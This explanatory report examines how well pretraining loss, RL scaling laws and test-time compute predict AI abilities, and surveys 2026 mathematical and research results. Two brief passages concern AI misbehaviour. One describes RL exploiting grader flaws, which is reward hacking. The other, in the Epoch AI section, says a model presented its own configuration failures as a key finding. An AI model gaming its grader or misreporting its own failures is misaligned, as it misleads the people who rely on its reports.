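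Scores can also fall with scale before they rise. One test, hindsight neglect, describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome, until GPT-4 got practically every case right. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline, and changing the scoring rule does not remove this kind of reversal.

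### Forecasting a task score before training

Researchers usually forecast a planned model's score on a task in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its compute. They then fit a second curve, often S-shaped, to the losses and task scores of existing models, and use it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of this method to forecast Llama 3's performance on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta fitted the first curve to runs of up to 10²² operations, using the loss on the correct answers rather than on general text. For the second curve, it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than those runs. The forecast for the largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was only slightly too low.

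OpenAI had published a more direct forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI took the share of attempts that passed each problem's tests, took the logarithm, averaged over a group of problems, and fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

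where C is compute, and a and k are constants. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, and that a small model passes 1% of the time. The left-hand side then goes from 4.6 to 2.3, 1.15 and 0.58, and the pass rate goes from 1% to 10%, 32% and 56%. The law is perfectly regular, although a person watching the pass rate would see a program that almost always failed become one that usually worked.

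OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, and they were mostly accurate. But it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by how well smaller models did on them. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so small models had to pass at least occasionally. It therefore works best for abilities that small models already have in a weak form. It can't extrapolate from a research problem that every small model fails on every attempt, unless someone can break the problem into steps and score those.

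*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, takes another approach, using benchmark results from about 100 existing public models. Three underlying scores accounted for nearly all the variation between models on the standard tests. Within a family of models, those scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against these scores, and results on simple tests predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many actions.

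That makes it easier to estimate a model's score on a new or expensive test. To forecast the score of a model that nobody has trained yet, the forecaster must first guess that model's underlying scores. The relationship also comes from models trained with past methods. If a developer finds a technique that improves agent work but leaves scores on the simple tests unchanged, the prediction will be too low.

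### Where the forecasts fail

Because successful forecasts attract attention, they can make scaling on ordinary tasks look more predictable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed data from two earlier collections of models. They found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same. In the other cases, scores rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped. Changing either text or the task could also change how scores scaled, and a task that scaled predictably in one laboratory's setup did not always do so in another's.

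The 39% figure probably understates how predictable the strongest models are. Most of the models in the two collections were small, and small models score near chance on many tests, so there may have been little trend to find. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better measurement and fitting methods might solve some of the problems. Still, their result suggests that a forecaster should show that a regular relationship exists for the task in question before relying on it.

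Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from loss partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong option 0.03, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct option has fallen by 0.69, a large improvement, but the larger model still picks the wrong answer and scores zero. To forecast the score, a researcher needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, and a scaling law for loss on correct text doesn't predict that.

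Errors also grow between the two stages. In the ten-step example, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss per step changes the predicted success rate by a factor of about 1.2. With a hundred steps, the same error changes it by a factor of more than 7. A loss forecast that is accurate enough to choose a model's size can therefore be far too rough to predict whether the model will complete a long proof.

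Training text seems to be the most important thing to hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This helps reconcile Du's orderly curves with many of Lourie's exceptions. Two models can have the same loss on web pages even if one was trained on much more code, and we would expect that one to program better.

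Average scores across many tasks follow more regular trends than scores on single tasks. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula used only the base model's loss, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and the release date, and it explained 90% of the variation in scores. This is a surprisingly close fit for models from several developers with different training data. At the same loss, however, a model released a year later scored about 7 points higher, because developers had improved what they did after pretraining. The formula was also fitted to models that already existed, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the strongest closed models.

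There is some reason for that doubt. OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but Techkoll reports no matching jump in the ECI. A forecaster who knew about the fall in advance, and relied on that alone, would probably have predicted one.

### Which abilities arrive at which loss?

Pachocki nevertheless links levels of loss to abilities. According to the summary by overfeed.news, the OpenAI model that reached a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range is 0.07, nearly as large as the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. His expectation is therefore reasonable if equal falls in loss bring comparable changes in ability.

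However, the expectation isn't about any particular ability. In the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that current tests may not cover them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in the measure. Two of them affect forecasting. Loss isn't tied to evaluations that people could act on, and its lowest possible value is unknown, so nobody can say how much more could be gained by improving prediction beyond 0.69.

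The evidence for the pairing also comes from only one company and one small set of code, and the loss levels don't carry over to other companies' models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. More importantly, the pairing attributes the abilities entirely to pretraining. The same loss level can correspond to very different abilities, as it did for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, depending on what the developer does after pretraining. The mathematical results may have needed a base model at 0.76, but to know, we would have to see how a base model at 0.85 performs after the same later training.

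Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, said in response to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis (quoted by Mowshowitz). The forecast of GPT-4's programming performance is only a partial exception, because it used compute to predict the pass rate on a known set of exercises, not which new kinds of work would become possible at a given loss. No published forecast placed research mathematics at 0.76 before the results appeared.

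Yudkowsky's point is compatible with loss and ability being closely related. Among models with similar training data and similar later training, a lower loss is good evidence that a model will do better on average across many tasks. For a familiar task on which smaller models sometimes succeed, researchers can often use the loss to make a usable forecast of a model's score. They can't yet tell from a loss of 0.69 what kind of reasoning a model will have acquired, because that depends on which tokens it predicts better, how many correct steps the work requires, and how the developer trains the model afterwards.

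## What do reinforcement learning and longer thinking add?

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is much better at reasoning. When Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026, he compared the pretraining losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists four OpenAI models:

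| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in score. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, and by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140.

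The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is the combined effect of everything that happened after pretraining. RL probably accounts for much of it, but o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4o usually answers straight away, and OpenAI may have improved other parts of post-training.

### Learning from checked answers

RL on a checkable task repeats a cycle. The developer gives the model a problem, perhaps a competition question whose answer is 204, and has it write 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with 204 and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get a weight for each solution. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens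 of solutions with positive weights more probable and those of solutions with negative weights less probable. GRPO, a common version of this method, also rescales the weights by how much the rewards vary.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle at a scale a university can afford. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 solutions to each, for a total of about 1.6 million solutions. Each solution could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

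The model never sees a better solution than the ones it wrote itself. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, so most of the compute spent on that problem is wasted. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

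The method is also crude, because it reinforces every token in a successful solution equally, including those in a false start that the model later abandoned. Over many samples, helpful steps appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so their reinforcement adds up, while the effects on other steps mostly cancel out.

### How the gains depend on compute

When it released o3, OpenAI wrote that large-scale RL follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. It had increased both training compute and thinking compute tenfold and still saw clear gains. There are two competing formulas for this trend.

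Devvrit Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, and C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

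The alternative to the S-curve is a log-linear rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The table compares the two for R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.70 and B = 1, with the log-linear rule chosen to match the S-curve's height and slope at Cmid.

| RL compute, relative to Cmid | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
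| 2 | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 66% | 73% |
| 100 | 70% | 96% |

Over a fourfold range of compute around the middle of the curve (Cmid), the two laws give nearly the same scores. At 100 times Cmid they differ by 26 points, and at 1,000 times Cmid the log-linear law would give an impossible score of 119%. A researcher who has data only from the middle of the curve therefore can't tell whether a plateau is near.

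Khatri and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the early part of long training runs and predicting the rest. The predictions held up to about twice the compute used for the fit for a model with 8 billion parameters, and nearly three times for a larger one. They found that some choices in the training recipe mainly change how quickly a model approaches its ceiling, while others change the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau can therefore result from a fault in one recipe, and fixing that fault may remove it.

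In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both laws' predictions over a similar increase in compute. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps of two runs, then compared the predictions with the results up to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run with 5,000 added programming problems began to level off, as the S-shaped law had predicted. Which law predicted better therefore depended on the training problems, even with the same model and method.

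Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues couldn't have seen this difference because they had tested only on problems of the same kind as their training problems.

The longest successful extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play a spaceship shooter and a survival game. Their fitted laws predicted results accurately at ten times the compute. They then used the laws to configure a run with a hundred times the compute, which set a record in the survival game.

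This worked only after they changed the measure of success. They couldn't extrapolate the average game score, because one new skill can suddenly unlock a large reward, so they ranked the agents against one another with Elo ratings, as in chess. The best network size also didn't grow steadily in the survival game, and they argue that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment. The hundredfold figure is weak evidence about models like o3, because their agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model begins RL with what it learned in pretraining.

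No public test of RL scaling laws on language models covers a range close to the one over which the Chinchilla law guided a successful design. The evidence for RL laws supports using the first half of a training run to plan the second half, but it gives little support for a forecast at a thousand times the compute.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use thinking compute to produce one longer chain of reasoning, in which it can check a result, find a contradiction and start again. It can also use that compute to make many separate attempts, from which a person or program picks one.

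RL makes longer reasoning more useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a base model with RL, without any worked examples of long reasoning. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands because longer solutions were right more often. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

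For repeated attempts, suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A model that almost always fails on a single try can therefore be nearly reliable over a few hundred, as long as there is a way to recognise the right answer.

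This improvement depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems, as well as on its average success rate. Suppose two models both score 1% on a benchmark. The first has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the second always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others. With 256 attempts per problem, the first solves about 92% of the problems at least once, and the second still solves 1%. Real models fall in between, because they have some chance of solving some problems and practically none of solving others.

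The gain also depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose the checker for the earlier model with p = 0.01 accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Then 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 right answers and 99 accepted wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. More attempts will produce more accepted answers, but the same share of them will be wrong. A formal proof checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, but a human or a model judging a research proposal often will.

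Without a checker, a developer can sample many attempts and take the most common answer. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest reach many different wrong ones, voting selects the right answer. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, voting selects that answer instead, and sampling more attempts doesn't help.

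A September 2026 study of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models found diminishing returns to scale. Larger models were more capable, but their token efficiency (how much a model achieves with a given number of tokens) was no better. The study is weak evidence about the strongest models. DeepSeek made the distilled models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training existing open-weight models to imitate R1's written solutions, and did not then train them with RL. They may all have inherited R1's long-winded style. A company that applies RL to its own model can reward short solutions directly, so its token efficiency could improve with scale even if the distilled models' did not.

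### Why OpenAI's loss broke its trend and test scores did not

OpenAI's loss shows a break that doesn't appear in the ECI or METR's capability index. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December 2026 that better use of long outputs may explain the difference, Techkoll reports. Both indices let models write at length, and they suggest that OpenAI's models have varied over time in how well they predict text relative to how well they use extra tokens.

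Better use of long outputs could keep a trend smooth even when the base model improves unevenly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model scores 100 points with a limit of 1,000 tokens and gains 10 points each time the limit rises tenfold, so it scores 120 with 100,000 tokens. The next year, its developer leaves the base model alone but improves its use of tokens. Each tenfold increase now adds 17 points, and the score with 100,000 tokens is 134. In the third year, a better base model adds 10 points at any length and each tenfold increase adds 19, for a score of 148. The score with 100,000 tokens has risen by 14 points both times, while the score with 1,000 tokens stayed at 100 the first time and rose to 110 the second.

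The METR researchers' explanation works only if gains from longer output slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. This could happen if a company moved its researchers and compute from one to the other, but the timing may also seem too convenient. Testing old and new models at the same small token limit would help check the explanation. If it is right, the scores should show a break in 2026 like the one in the loss. METR publishes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and this one presents the explanation only as a possibility.

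### Does RL create ability or sharpen it?

RL may only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If so, its gains should end once the model reliably does the best it could do before training. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models often solved more.

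The effect can occur with just two problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero, because the model no longer tries the unusual approach that B needs. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is about 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

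*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reported the opposite result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. The trained model beat the starting model even when both had many attempts at each problem, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from short training runs and from tests on which the base models already had a fair chance.

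A model learns nothing when all its attempts fail. *DELTA-Code* (2025), by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, addressed this on some families of artificial programming problems by first giving partial credit for passing some of the tests and later requiring complete solutions. After a long period of training with almost no success, the model learned to solve problems that its base model had not solved in any sampled attempt.

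Grading only final answers can also make base models look better at reasoning than they are. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one, and a model's guesses are better than random. In a 2026 reply to the sharpening view, Xumeng Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. Cheng and colleagues cite their work as showing that this requirement can change which model scores higher.

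Cheng and colleagues saw both patterns in their own experiments. The more common one matched Yue's result: RL raised the score on the first attempt but lowered it after 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score after 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of competitive programming problems, scores moved in opposite directions for the two Qwen runs, which differed only in the added programming data.

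They also collected solutions to 240 questions from the model, 16 per question before RL and 16 after, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the sharpening view predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model had not used on the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

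That 12.7% doesn't prove that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues analyze a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that changing the probabilities of existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems the model solves. For example, if the base model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of success in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to once in 500, the chance becomes 87%. Counting solved problems would make this look like a new ability, even though the base model already had the strategy.

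The difference between creating abilities and sharpening existing ones matters less than it first seems for how far RL can go, because making existing steps more likely can turn a practically impossible task into a feasible one. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle its base version could write any proof. But if a solution needs 20 unusual steps, each of which the base model takes with probability 0.1, it would write the whole solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds about 12% of the time.

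The sharpening view is still right that RL depends on pretraining. RL needs some early success to build on, which can come from the base model, easier problems or partial credit. If a base model takes one of the 20 steps with a probability of one in a billion, none of these is likely to help, and the developer needs a better base model or examples to imitate.

### What RL costs

Toby Ord thinks the gains from RL require a very large amount of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published of o1's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against thinking compute. A hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The line for RL compute was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

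Ord thinks early increases in RL added little to total training compute because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. He expects developers to rely more on giving models extra compute to think, which they or their customers must pay for with every answer.

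In another essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord gave one reason RL takes so much computation. In pretraining, every token gives the model feedback. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before receiving at most one bit of information. He estimates that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computing time.

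Bits are an imperfect measure of what a model learns, though. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, wording and punctuation, whereas the one bit from RL is about whether the reasoning worked. The slopes also come from one test and one family of models, and Khatri's results suggest that a better recipe can change both the slope and the ceiling. Ord's argument is strongest as a warning against extrapolating from the early gains, which came when a tenfold increase in RL compute still cost little.

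Epoch AI had similarly concluded in 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months for long. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the RL compute of o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ operations on R1's RL stage, which cost about $1 million and took 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, or roughly 170 times as many. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

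RL compute seems to have grown about as Epoch AI expected. In July 2025, xAI presented its model Grok 4 as having used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. OpenAI's scores also rose more slowly for a while. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October. The difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error.

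But the best score across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year, with no lasting slowdown. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 because it got the gains from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. If so, the industry trend stayed up partly because Anthropic's period of rapid RL growth began as OpenAI's was ending, and this can happen only while some leading company still has room to catch up.

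Other sources of progress could also have made up for slower growth in RL compute. OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, and Epoch AI had said that most of the early gains might have come from new data and better algorithms rather than compute. Companies don't publish how much compute each stage uses, so outsiders can't separate these effects. Developers also need a growing supply of suitable problems, and they may spend far more on experiments to find good problems and rewards than on the final training run.

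### From checkable tasks to other kinds

Most RL for reasoning trains models on mathematics and programming problems, so much of its value depends on whether the improvement carries over to other subjects. It may, because habits such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases are useful in many fields. Maggie Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that, compared with training a model to imitate worked solutions, RL on mathematics helped more with other subjects and damaged fewer of the model's existing abilities.

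Cheng and colleagues found a less regular pattern. RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effect on other subjects depended on the model. When they trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same problems, scores on many other tests rose for one model and fell for the other. Adding programming problems improved programming but didn't raise scores on every test. Training by imitation was usually worse than RL, and it lowered Gemma's scores on all the tests outside mathematics. However, the Qwen model trained by imitation did better than the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

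Their simplified model may explain the irregularity. When RL makes a strategy more likely on one problem, it also makes it more likely on problems that the network represents in a similar way. This helps if the strategy works on those problems too, but hurts if they need a strategy that training has suppressed. For example, a habit of settling quickly on a single numerical answer would help in a competition but could hurt in a medical case where the doctor should keep several diagnoses open.

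Most of these tests still have fixed answers, so they measure transfer from one checkable task to another. There is less evidence about transfer to open-ended work. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its measures focused heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

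Developers can also apply RL to open-ended tasks directly, by having people or other models grade the attempts. Models are fast enough to grade millions of long reports, which people are not, but RL will strengthen whatever earns a high grade, including features that the grader wrongly rewards. If the grader gives slightly better marks to reports that sound confident, training will produce more confident reports whether or not their conclusions are better. More RL compute makes this problem worse, because the model being trained has more chances to find the grader's mistakes.

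## How do the strongest models compare with human reasoners?

By December 2026, the strongest models had reached expert level or better in parts of mathematics on problems whose answers can be checked, and had settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. On open-ended work they were still mostly below expert level, though on some tasks not by much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but people disagree about how much such scores mean.

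### Proofs and algorithms

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers all lie on one vertical line. In August 2026, Anthropic published a partial result on it. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. They tested ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

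They raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but didn't prove the hypothesis. The proof of this bound combined several mathematicians' earlier work in a new way. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going". Two Anthropic mathematicians then checked the argument, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

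Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. But on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had checked the August result, released a full proof found with Claude. This time an expert helped choose the direction, as Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

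The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break, so people had to rely on computers to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used further computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

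An internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. In the 3SUM problem, a program must determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in an n-point network, which took about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. They had to follow the argument to improve it, so their work also served as a check.

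The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments now need a new basis.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. People had chosen about 4,000 problems and mostly given the model a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. The other 400 or so need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 a day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction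 Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere is also smoothly a sphere. Two spaces are topologically the same if one can be deformed into the other without tearing or gluing. They are smoothly the same if the transformation also has no sharp corners or creases in either direction. OpenAI's internal model found counterexamples, called exotic spheres, and presented them in six papers totalling about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026).

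The model gave two proofs, one of which depends heavily on earlier human work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that this proof follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop. It uses "lasagna modules", algebraic objects that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined for studying four-dimensional spaces. The other proof uses monopoles, solutions to certain equations from physics. OpenAI translated this second proof into Lean.

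A separate build report records that Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The Lean proof establishes that a counterexample exists. It doesn't cover some other results in the six papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. With any formal proof, people must also check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) starts with this question.

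### How high is the success rate?

OpenAI's model made progress on 372 open problems, about 9% of those it received. That rate is low, but no mathematician could have made progress on so many open problems in a single project. Models are far more reliable on hard problems with known answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

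Failed attempts do unusually little harm in research mathematics, because a correct proof keeps its full value however many of them came before it. Claude's 650 unsuccessful ideas used some of Anthropic's computing power but had no other downside. The mathematical results therefore show what models can do at their best, when there is a reliable way to discard their failures. But an employer who uses whatever a model returns needs its typical performance to be good.

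Coding tasks with automatic scoring give some evidence on typical performance. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation. Models do worse when the code is part of a company's real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's own figures that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the tasks models can reliably finish inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply.

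### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results by hand against requirements they would also expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, with an average of 65%.

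Some of the models' mistakes were basic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic it had to design, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style.

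In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking them to review their output would not have fixed the problem.

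A model can average 82% and still fail every task, just as a model that gets most steps right can fail most long calculations. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. As scores rise, the number of tasks that Epoch AI can hand over to models may therefore stay near zero for a while and then grow quickly.

Epoch AI also drops tasks once models can do them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will make models look worse than a random sample of the group's work would.

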